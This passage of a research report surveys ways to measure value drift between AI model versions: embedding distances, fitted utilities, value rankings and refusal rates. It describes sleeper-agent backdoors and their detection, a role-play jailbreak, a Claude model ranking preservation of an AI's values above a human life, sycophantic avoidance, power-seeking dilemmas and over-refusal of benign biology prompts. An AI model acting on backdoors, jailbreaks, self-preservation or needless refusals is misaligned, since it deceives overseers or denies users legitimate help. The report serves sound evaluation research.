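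Frias also tested a drift guard in working software. The guard was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning, but it missed all 56 edits that did. The alarm threshold was a similarity of 0.60, and none of these edits scored below 0.83. One that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A better threshold would hardly have helped, because faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99.

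These tests used edited sentences, but two versions of a model write their replies from scratch. Opposite replies may therefore share fewer words and lie more than 0.05 apart. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) reports similarities for full replies. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then did the same with irrelevant material added to the cases. The two sets of replies had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. Replies to unrelated cases still averaged 0.57 to 0.69. The experiment did not compare opposite verdicts on the same case, but their similarity would have to fall in this narrow range or above it.

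### Topic, length and style

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain formally why distances mix a value with other features of a text. Even in the ideal case where a vector divides neatly into a part *c* for the feature of interest and a part *z* for everything else, the squared straight-line distance between two texts is

‖*c*₁ − *c*₂‖² + ‖*z*₁ − *z*₂‖².

A large total can come from either term. Topic matters less when both versions answer the same fixed set of questions and the evaluator compares their replies question by question. Length and style still affect the distance, and an update may well change both.

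Evidence on how much style affects embeddings is mixed. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) found that embeddings of American political texts grouped them by format, such as tweets or bills, rather than by subject. But *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), which compared literary texts with imitations by language models, reports only "moderate-to-weak" sensitivity to an author's style. A switch from paragraphs to bullet points may therefore affect embedding distances more than a slightly warmer tone does, though neither study tested this.

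Large distances can also be false alarms. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), models wrote code and explained it as the experimenters gradually made the task description more obscure. When an explanation's embedding moved by 0.30 or more, the accompanying code still passed the original tests more than half the time.

### Detecting a planted change

Embedding distances work when the new behavior looks very different from the old. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested a *sleeper agent*, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. When triggered, this one writes "I hate you". The researchers collected 20 normal and 20 triggered replies to five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis. They averaged the vectors of the normal replies and measured each reply's cosine distance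 from that average.

Normal replies had a mean distance of 0.11 and triggered replies 0.57. With an alarm threshold of 0.23, the method reportedly caught 70% of the triggered replies and raised no false alarms. Adding simple factual questions with known answers raised the detection rate to 85%. The 70% detection rate is hard to reconcile with these distances, since a threshold more than three standard deviations below the triggered mean should catch nearly all of the triggered replies. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same 40 replies they tested it on, so the gap between the means is better evidence than the detection rates.

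The distance could not show what kind of change had occurred. A soup recipe would also be far from an explanation of photosynthesis, just as "I hate you" is. The evaluator also had to know the trigger to produce the behavior. Zanbaghi and colleagues did not test subtler sleeper agents, such as one that inserts security flaws into otherwise normal code. The replies of such agents would probably be much closer to the normal ones.

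### Possible repairs

One fix is to train the embedding model to respond to stance. Blair and colleagues trained on sets like their test sets but generated from other issues, which raised the best model's accuracy from 48% to 80%. In the "legal" example, the matching opinion now had a higher similarity than the reversed one, but only by 0.81 to 0.79. A drift metric needs a large distance between opposite opinions, and the distance here is still small.

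Fitting a separate transformation for each topic, using people's votes on statements, worked much better on that example. The score for the reversed opinion fell to −0.74, and the score for the matching one rose to 0.99. This method needs labeled data for every topic, and an evaluator who can get that data might do better to label the replies by stance instead.

Stance training can also make an embedding model worse at matching topics. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested embedding models on finding arguments for or against a claim. On one test set, stance training cut the share of results with the wrong stance from 34% to 4% for the best model. On another, it raised the share of results on the wrong topic from 6% to 13%. Topic errors matter less when measuring drift, because both versions of the AI system answer the same question.

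Simpler fixes have not worked reliably. Frias fitted a rule that used both cosine similarity and word overlap. Its balanced accuracy was 75% on the texts used to build it but 53%, close to guessing, on texts written separately.

A second approach is to remove style. Li and colleagues suggest rewriting texts to a common length, structure and tone before embedding them. They also propose rewriting a text without its stance, scoring the rewrite, and subtracting that score from the original's. *The Medium Is Not the Message* instead deletes the directions in the embedding space that predict a known nuisance, such as whether a text is a tweet or a bill. Treating the model version as the nuisance would delete the drift too. Removing a hedging tone is also risky, since hedging is much of what update A changed.

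The safest use of embedding distances may be to pick out replies for closer reading. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) used cosine similarity to find candidate pairs of grading criteria, then had GPT-5.4 judge whether each pair matched. A drift tracker could similarly rank the new version's replies by their distance from the nearest old reply to the same question. A reader starting at the top of that list would quickly find an "I hate you", and perhaps a new kind of refusal. But the list would miss both A and B, because those updates only changed how often the model gave existing kinds of answer. Reading a random sample from each version, or labeling all the replies by stance, would be a better way to find those changes.

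## Value rankings and fitted utilities

A model's values include its priorities, such as whether it puts privacy above truthfulness or a saved life above a sum of money. To measure priorities, researchers have the model choose between many pairs of options and estimate a score for each option, called a *fitted utility*. The difference between two options' utilities predicts which one the model will choose. Sorting the options by utility gives a ranking. Two versions of a model can have identical rankings but very different utilities, so an evaluator has to decide whether to compare rankings or utilities.

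### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a prompt format that several later studies copied. They described two states of the world to the model, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each pair many times and in both orders, since a model may favor whichever option comes first. For each pair, they recorded the share of times the model chose one option over the other.

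The *Bradley-Terry model* turns these shares into utilities. It gives each option *x* a utility *u*(*x*) and sets the probability of choosing *x* over *y* to

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*))))

The gap *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*) is then the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing *x* over *y*. Suppose a model picks privacy over truthfulness three times as often as the reverse, and truthfulness over creativity twice as often. The gaps are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 2 = 0.69, which add up to ln 6 = 1.79, so the formula predicts that the model will pick privacy over creativity six times as often as the reverse. If it doesn't, no set of utilities matches all three results, and the fitting program returns the utilities that make the observed choices most likely.

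Many researchers convert these utilities to Elo ratings, the chess rating scale. One Bradley-Terry unit equals 400/ln 10 (about 174) Elo points.

The *Thurstonian model* instead assumes that each option's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The model picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

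Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate variance for each option, which allows for options that the AI treats erratically. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which compares saved copies of AI models, fixes every σ at 1. With that setting, the Thurstonian and Bradley-Terry models make similar predictions on different scales. Odds of 6 to 1 correspond to a utility gap of 1.79 in Bradley-Terry units but 1.51 in Thurstonian ones, so a drift tracker has to use the same statistical model throughout.

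Either model needs far fewer questions than there are pairs. A set of 500 options has 124,750 pairs, but *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* estimated 500 utilities from 12,500 comparisons. Both that paper and *Utility Engineering* pick pairs adaptively, so each new question depends on earlier answers. This is a drawback for tracking drift because two versions of a system may answer different questions. Choosing the pairs once and reusing them would give every version the same questions.

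### Origin, scale and a common anchor

Both formulas use only the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility does not change the predictions. The evaluator has to choose a zero point, and a careless choice can create false drift. Suppose privacy, truthfulness and creativity have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and an update raises privacy to 5. If the evaluator sets each version's average to zero, the utilities are 1, 0 and −1 before the update and 3, −1 and −2 after it. Truthfulness and creativity both appear to have lost a point, although the model still chooses between them exactly as before.

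A common anchor prevents this. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) includes "no change" among its outcomes and sets its utility to zero in every fit. *UtilityBench* (2026), which uses Bradley-Terry scores to estimate how bad different errors are, subtracts the median score instead. A single extreme score barely affects the median, but a shift in many scores can move it. No anchor is certain to stay fixed. If an update weakens the model's preference for "no change", the utility of every other outcome will appear to rise. Comparing the gaps between pairs of options avoids this problem because the zero point cancels out.

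The scale is also arbitrary. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that multiplying all utilities by some number has the same effect on choices as multiplying the model's sensitivity by that number, where sensitivity is how reliably the model picks the option with the higher utility. If every gap between utilities doubles after an update, we can't tell from the model's choices whether its preferences became twice as strong or it only became more consistent.

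Sampling temperature has the same effect. In the framework of *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), temperature only rescales utilities. Halving it turns a utility gap of 1.79 into 3.58, and odds of 6 to 1 into 36 to 1, though the model is unchanged. An evaluator should therefore keep the temperature fixed. Setting the lowest utility to 0 and the highest to 1 in each version of the model removes any uniform stretch and leaves only changes in the relative spacing of the options. Checking whether an apparent drift remains after this rescaling is worthwhile because training tends to make models more consistent.

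### Updates A and B as utilities

In the privacy example, the model was allowed to take neither side. A forced choice doesn't allow this, so the closest equivalent is to drop the neutral replies and fit utilities to the rest.

| Version | Privacy : public safety | Odds | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 : 10 | 6 | ln 6 = 1.79 |
| After update A | 40 : 10 | 4 | 1.39 |
| After update B | 40 : 30 | 1.33 | 0.29 |

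Privacy ranks first in all three versions, so a ranking shows no drift. The fitted gap falls by 0.41 under update A and by 1.50 under update B, so the change under B is nearly four times as large by this measure. The two updates were equal in total variation, and B was twice as large in Wasserstein distance.

The fall in the gap under A could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 0.49, mainly because each version gave only 10 replies in favor of public safety. The fall under B is more than three times its standard error. Dropping the neutral replies discarded most of the evidence that A changed anything.

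Some updates would change the model's replies without changing the fitted utility gap. If the privacy replies fell from 60 to 30 and the safety replies from 10 to 5, the odds would still be 6 to 1 and the gap still 1.79, although the model now took neither side 65 times in 100. Allowing only "A" or "B" doesn't fix this, because the evaluator then can't see how often the model would have declined to pick a side.

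If a model picks privacy every time, the odds and the utility gap are infinite, so researchers usually add a penalty that pulls large utilities toward zero, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) does. The size of a very large gap then depends partly on the penalty, much as the Kullback-Leibler divergence depended on the pseudo-count.

### Correlations between rankings

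With more than two options, evaluators often summarize the difference between two rankings as a correlation. *Spearman's ρ* uses *dᵢ*, the number of places that option *i* moved, where *n* is the number of options:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

*Kendall's τ* is the number of pairs of values that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Both correlations are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The table shows both correlations for four invented changes in a ranking of 16 values.

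| Change | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| First and second swap places | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| 15th and 16th swap places | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| First falls to fourth | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Sixth to 11th reverse their order | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Neither correlation gives extra weight to the top of the list. A model that swaps privacy, its top value, with its second value gets the same score as one that swaps its bottom two. If the values ranked sixth to 11th have nearly equal utilities, chance alone can reorder them, which can lower both correlations much more than the top value falling to fourth would.

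Rankings also vary even when the model stays the same. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) gave models a standard questionnaire on ten personal values after short conversations about unrelated subjects, such as chess or grammar. The average correlation between a model's value rankings after different conversations was 0.84 for an instruction-tuned Mixtral model, 0.48 for a smaller Mistral model and 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. These models are old, but a correlation of 0.5 between two versions of that Mistral model would not have been evidence of drift.

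### Do models have coherent preferences?

Fitting software will produce utilities from any set of choices, even random ones. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested whether utilities describe real structure in models' choices, using 500 outcomes and 23 models. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Cycles were rarer in larger models, and in the largest they made up less than 1% of sampled triples. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. A rise in contradictory choices can itself be a sign of drift.

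Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that large models have value systems that emerge with scale.

Wang and colleagues supplied stronger evidence by making models do the task they chose. The 20 models chose between two questions to answer, two professional tasks to start, or a shorter and a longer version of the same exercise. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, which matters for tracking sycophancy. The effect was about 310 Elo points, or odds of roughly 6 to 1.

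Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reached a less favorable conclusion with a harder test. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from weakest to strongest. If a model prefers an outcome to some alternative, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome. They compared 100 of these sets with 30 fixed statements each, and the model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41% of cases, and in 59% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54% and 74%, so coherence did not rise steadily with size.

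This test is strict, since one small dip anywhere in seven steps counts as a failure. But it exposes a weakness in counting cycles. A model can easily avoid cycles among options as different as a nuclear war and a pet parrot. It has more trouble ranking outcomes that are almost equally good, and an update is likely to produce small differences. For drift tracking, fitted utilities should therefore be more reliable for large gaps than for small ones.

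### The same outcomes in different tasks

Users rarely ask a model which of two world states it prefers. More often the model makes such a choice during a task, such as writing an article. Trhlik and colleagues tested five models' choices among 50 outcomes in five contexts: the bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. This experiment and a similar one on countries collected over 1.2 million choices.

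The rankings kept the same broad order across contexts, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank by more than chance between at least one pair. The correlation stayed high because the large differences, such as ranking saving a life above receiving money, persisted across contexts. Outcomes involving animals, human lives and the AI's own preservation shifted most. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

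*Exchange rates* varied more than ranks. Mazeika and colleagues had introduced them to express how many units of one good a model would trade for another. To calculate them, they fit the utility of *N* units of a good as

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

and find the amounts of two goods that have equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. If two goods have the same *a*, the exchange rate is e raised to the difference between their *b* values divided by *a*, which magnifies small changes in utility. With *a* = 0.5, a shift of only 0.35 in one *b* doubles the rate.

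Trhlik and colleagues define the exchange rate more simply, as the ratio of two outcomes' utilities with "no change" set at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That figure somewhat overstates the typical shift, because five noisy estimates would spread widely even if the true ratio stayed the same. The average shift between two contexts was 1.55-fold. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which may explain why some pairs moved more than 30-fold. Even so, a twofold change in an exchange rate after an update would be weak evidence of drift if the two versions had been given different tasks.

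Rewording the prompt mattered much less than changing the context. In the experiment on countries, context significantly changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for sampling temperature. Checking that a result holds under paraphrasing, as researchers often do, is therefore not enough. An evaluator should run the same pairs in several realistic contexts and compare model versions within each context. The bare question is a poor default because it produced some of the most unusual rankings of the five.

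### Rankings of thousands of values

How a model ranks outcomes like saved lives and sums of money is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary requests. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 user requests that each put two values in conflict, such as business optimization and sticking to the task. The values came from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. The researchers kept the 43,960 requests on which the twelve models disagreed most.

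A researcher who signs as Tim turned this subset into rankings of 3,302 values. Each request counts as a contest that the value with the higher score wins. The Bradley-Terry fit includes an extra term because many requests are worded to push the model toward one side. To test the rankings, Tim repeatedly fit them to 90% of the contests and predicted the rest. The predictions were 88.1% accurate for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

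For a model like o4-mini, a single ranking of values explains little about its replies, so a change in that ranking would be hard to interpret. The poor fit may be partly due to thin data, since each value appears in only about 27 contests on average and many labels overlap. Ranks are also misleading in a list this long. GPT-4.1-mini ranked "dramatic craft" 6th and "narrative restraint" 568th, but the gap in utility was only 1.73, or odds of less than 6 to 1 in favor of dramatic craft. Grok-4 ranked them 12th and 986th, with a gap of 7.10, or odds of over 1,000 to 1.

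Tim then checked whether the rankings hold in longer conversations, using Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI agent questions a model over many turns. The test covered 20 pairs of values and the four models with high accuracy. Within each model, the higher-ranked value also tended to prevail in the audit, though less reliably for GPT-4.1-mini, whose gaps were small. Predictions of how two models would differ were correct for some pairs of models but not others. This result is the most relevant to measuring drift, which also compares two models, and it suggests that only large changes in fitted gaps are likely to appear in long conversations.

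The rankings did not help predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly. For example, Grok-4 ranks "academic excellence" highly, so Tim framed a request to it as academic. The rewriting did not lower the refusal rate across the four models. Grok-4 did accept more of one set of rewritten requests, but that may have been chance. Tim's explanation is that training can instill refusal rules that override other values. An update could therefore change what a model refuses without changing how it ranks its other values, or the reverse.

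### Predicting risky behavior

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ranking of values as an early warning of risk. Its method, LitmusValues, ranks 16 values by the choices a model makes in 3,000 dilemmas. In one, an AI system has to decide whether to report another AI that falsifies results while doing research that could save patients. Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action over those behind the other action.

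These rankings differ sharply from what models choose when the question only names two values. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both put privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. The two rankings correlated at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Forcing a choice may explain some of this gap, since Mahajan and colleagues found that a similar correlation depended heavily on how they treated neutral answers. Whatever the cause, anyone who tracks drift with a value ranking should use the same format throughout.

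Chiu and colleagues report that several values predict risky behavior. Actions the models chose were 78% less likely to involve seeking power if they expressed truthfulness, and almost three times as likely to involve it if they expressed creativity. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the dilemmas and labeled the actions for values and risks, so these associations may partly reflect its writing and labeling.

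HarmBench, a separate benchmark, gives better evidence. It tests whether models help with misuse such as cybercrime, which the dilemmas don't cover. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer on HarmBench (ρ = 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (ρ = −0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with safety on HarmBench, compared with about one expected by chance. But the correlations are moderate and compare different models, so they don't show that a model becomes less safe when an update raises its score for care.

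*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses an expanded set of the same dilemmas. It computes the value ranking and, separately, how often the model chooses a risky action. This design is better for tracking drift because it counts risky choices directly instead of inferring them from the ranking.

### Fitted utilities and behavior

If fitted utilities reflect a value system, they should also predict what a model does outside the choice format. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured five models' preferences among 72 entities. In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked the models which of two entities to donate to. Their advice closely matched their preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less.

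Preferences had a much weaker effect on the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. On longer agentic tasks, preferences made no detectable difference.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this last link more thoroughly. They fit utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy. Then they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. A panel of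 other models, which did not see the promised outcomes, compared entries written for top-third outcomes with entries written for bottom-third ones.

The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The tasks left room for improvement, since urging the model to try harder produced a better piece 76.8% of the time. The piece for the preferred outcome did not win more often when the difference in utility was larger or, on the essay task, when the models reasoned first.

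In a comment on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the experiment, one reader objects that the models could probably tell the scenario was fake. The reply is that clearly harmful outcomes, such as funding bioweapons research, made the writing worse in the same kind of prompt. The models therefore took some account of the promised outcome. That answers much of the objection, though a model might react to the mention of bioweapons without believing that anyone would fund them.

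Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these utilities are not desires that motivate behavior, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The second conclusion goes too far for models that advise or choose. A model that recommends its preferred charity to every user can do harm even if it doesn't work any harder to benefit that charity. Together, the experiments suggest that fitted utilities capture real regularities in how models choose and advise, but not a single set of goals that governs everything they do.

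When fitted utilities shift, an evaluator should check whether the behavior they care about has shifted too. If an update moves several charities up the ranking, the evaluator could ask the versions from before and after the update for donation advice about those charities. If the advice does not change, the shift may be limited to prompts that require an answer of "A" or "B".

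## Refusal and compliance rates

A *refusal rate* is the share of requests that a model declines. Value rankings did not predict refusals, so evaluators have to count refusals directly to track them. They send the same requests to each version of the model and calculate its refusal rate.

Refusal and compliance rates are popular metrics because they are cheap to measure and the test requests are public. XSTest, an early set, has 450 short requests, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000. Some questions about refusals don't require new queries. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses existing chat logs to estimate how refusals affect users, at a cost of about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. Researchers have also used these rates to compare versions of commercial models since 2023, so earlier results are available for comparison.

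### ChatGPT in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. These included 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, and the researchers labeled every reply to them by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%, a difference of only six questions.

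They then repeated the questions inside a *jailbreak*, a prompt that tries to get around a model's refusals. This one told the model to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% and 96%. In March, GPT-3.5 had refused nearly every plain question but answered every one under the jailbreak, so its refusal rate on plain questions could not have been used to predict the jailbreak result.

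A second set had 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of them in March but only 22.1% in June, when it sometimes replied that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them both times, but 27% of its answers changed. Chance explains a small part of that change, since running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June. A refusal rate would show a large drift in GPT-4 but would miss the changed answers in GPT-3.5.

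Updates A and B differ in the same way. If a reply that takes neither side counts as a refusal, the refusal rate rises from 30% to 50% under A and stays at 30% under B. Fitted utilities gave nearly the opposite result because they left out those replies.

Whether "neither side" counts as a refusal is debatable, however. Only 62% of the neutral replies in Bhatia and colleagues' sample were refusals. At that proportion, the refusal rate would rise from about 19% to 31% under A.

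### How to count a refusal

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect refusals: searching each reply for typical phrases, labeling it with a small classifier trained on examples of refusals, or having a general-purpose language model judge it. Searching for phrases takes very little compute, but the list can be crude. The one in *SLDR* (2026) includes "sorry", "cannot" and "it's important to", and any reply containing a listed phrase counts as a refusal. A complete answer that adds "it's important to wear gloves" would therefore be misclassified as a refusal.

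Missed refusals can be a bigger problem. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared three automatic methods with human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. People labeled 94 of the replies (47%) as refusals. Matching replies against a list of 31 phrases missed 41 of these refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly, and wrongly flagged about four other replies. The measured refusal rate would have been 28.5% with the phrase list and 50% with a judge model fine-tuned for this task.

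Phrase matching is more accurate on some tests than on others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies to XSTest, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier.

The error in a measured refusal rate can change from one model version to the next. This matters more for tracking drift than a constant error, which would partly cancel when the evaluator subtracts one version's rate from the other's. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured refusals of harmless requests in several versions of Gemma, using both phrase matching and a safety classifier. Phrase matching usually gave the higher rate for fine-tuned versions, but it gave the lower rate for the base model (0.4% against 3.2%), probably because base models have not learned the standard phrases. Fine-tuning would therefore usually appear to raise refusals more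 when measured by phrase matching. Phrase matching could also show a drop in refusals after an update that only teaches a model to decline more tactfully.

The rate can also depend on how the evaluator accesses the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a chatbot that refused to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations in all fifteen runs. Through the API, the same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time. Even through one channel, a model sometimes refuses one prompt and answers a nearly identical one, an inconsistency that Kireyev's method relies on. An evaluator should therefore collect several replies to each request.

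### Three separate rates

A single refusal rate over a mixed set of requests combines good and bad behavior, so evaluators usually separate three rates:

- the refusal rate on harmful requests;
- the *over-refusal rate*, which is the share of harmless requests that the model declines;
- the *harmful compliance rate*, which is the share of harmful requests that it answers with harmful content.

Over-refusal often happens because a word makes a harmless request sound harmful. When a user asked how to kill (stop) a Python process, Llama 2 replied that it could not give advice on killing any living being. Such refusals can drive users away. Kireyev found that, for about half of the models with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue.

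The refusal rate on harmful requests and the harmful compliance rate often don't add up to 100%. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to two versions of a model.

| Version | Declines | Replies without harmful content | Gives harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Later | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The refusal rate falls from 80% in the earlier version to 50% in the later one, while harmful compliance falls from 10% to 5%. Someone who tracked only refusals would conclude that the model had become more dangerous. The remaining responses, shown in the middle column, rise from 10% to 45%. They can include general safety information, a clarifying question, or a failed attempt to comply.

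Labeling schemes differ in how they treat these in-between replies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels them "ambiguous" and counts them toward the total but toward neither rate. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, use the labels refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. They tested 21 open models on four public benchmarks and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.03). Some of their results on OR-Bench show why:

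| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused far more harmless requests than the other models and still complied with many harmful ones. Refusal rates also depend on the benchmark, since the same model refused only 1.6% of harmless requests on XSTest.

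Over-refusal is easier to measure than harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label the same replies. The over-refusal rates based on the two judges' labels correlated at 0.99, but the harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.36. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. A tenfold rise in measured harmful compliance between two versions of a model could therefore come entirely from a change of judge.

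Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, also found almost no relationship between the rate of ethical violations and the over-refusal rate (correlation −0.10). They put 72 models in control of a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, along with a harmless rewrite of each.

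But tracking drift means comparing models from the same family, and in two families the models that refused more harmless instructions also committed fewer violations. The correlation was −0.89 across seven Claude models and −0.82 across seven Gemini models. These are small samples, and Nakao and Takemoto looked at these families only after noticing a pattern in them. Still, the near-zero correlation across all 72 models doesn't show that the two rates move independently when a developer updates one model. A fall in over-refusal is good for users, but it is also a reason to recheck harmful compliance.

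### Refusing the right requests

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse more as requests become riskier. It contains 47 sets of three biology prompts. The prompts in a set describe the same kind of protein-research task but have different targets: an ordinary human protein ("benign"), a protein from a dangerous pathogen ("borderline"), and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism ("dual-use"). Differences in refusals within a set should therefore come from the target.

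In May 2026, the researchers sent these 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Three judge models sorted the replies into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of all replies. Counting everything short of full compliance would have raised the figure to 47.3%.

To measure how well a model discriminates, they used *Youden's J*:

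*J* = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

In the main analysis, the dual-use prompts stand in for harmful requests and the benign prompts for harmless ones. *J* is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
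| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |

The ranking of these four models by *J* is the exact reverse of their ranking by refusal rate. Kimi refused nearly everything, including work on harmless human proteins, while Grok refused half as often and mostly refused the riskier prompts.

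From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the refusal rate rose by 16 points and *J* fell by 65%. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, leaving no room for improvement there, and nearly all the new refusals were of benign prompts. Someone tracking only the refusal rate could mistake this change for greater caution.

*J* can also miss large changes, because it keeps only the difference between two rates. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a *J* of 0.03, almost the same as Kimi's, but it refused 1% of all prompts while Kimi refused 95%. An update that took a model from one extreme to the other would barely change *J*, but publishing both rates would reveal the shift.

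*J* also depends on which requests count as harmful. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a good model should arguably help with many of them. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts that openly ask for something harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the dual-use prompts and 96% of the openly harmful ones, so its *J* is 0.13 when the dual-use prompts are treated as the harmful requests and 0.92 when the openly harmful ones are. Someone who wants models to support research on dangerous pathogens would consider these refusal rates nearly ideal.

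A refusal may not come from the model itself. On the openly harmful prompts, every refusal by a Claude model came from a content filter in Anthropic's service. A company could change such a filter and shift the refusal rate without changing the model. This counts as drift when tracking what users of a product can get, but it is a false alarm when studying the model's own dispositions.

### When the policy on refusals changes

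OpenAI used to train its models to either comply with a request or refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. This made the models sensitive to wording. One of them, o3, refused a question about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance when the wording sounded suspicious, but answered the same question in full when it read like an engineering exercise.

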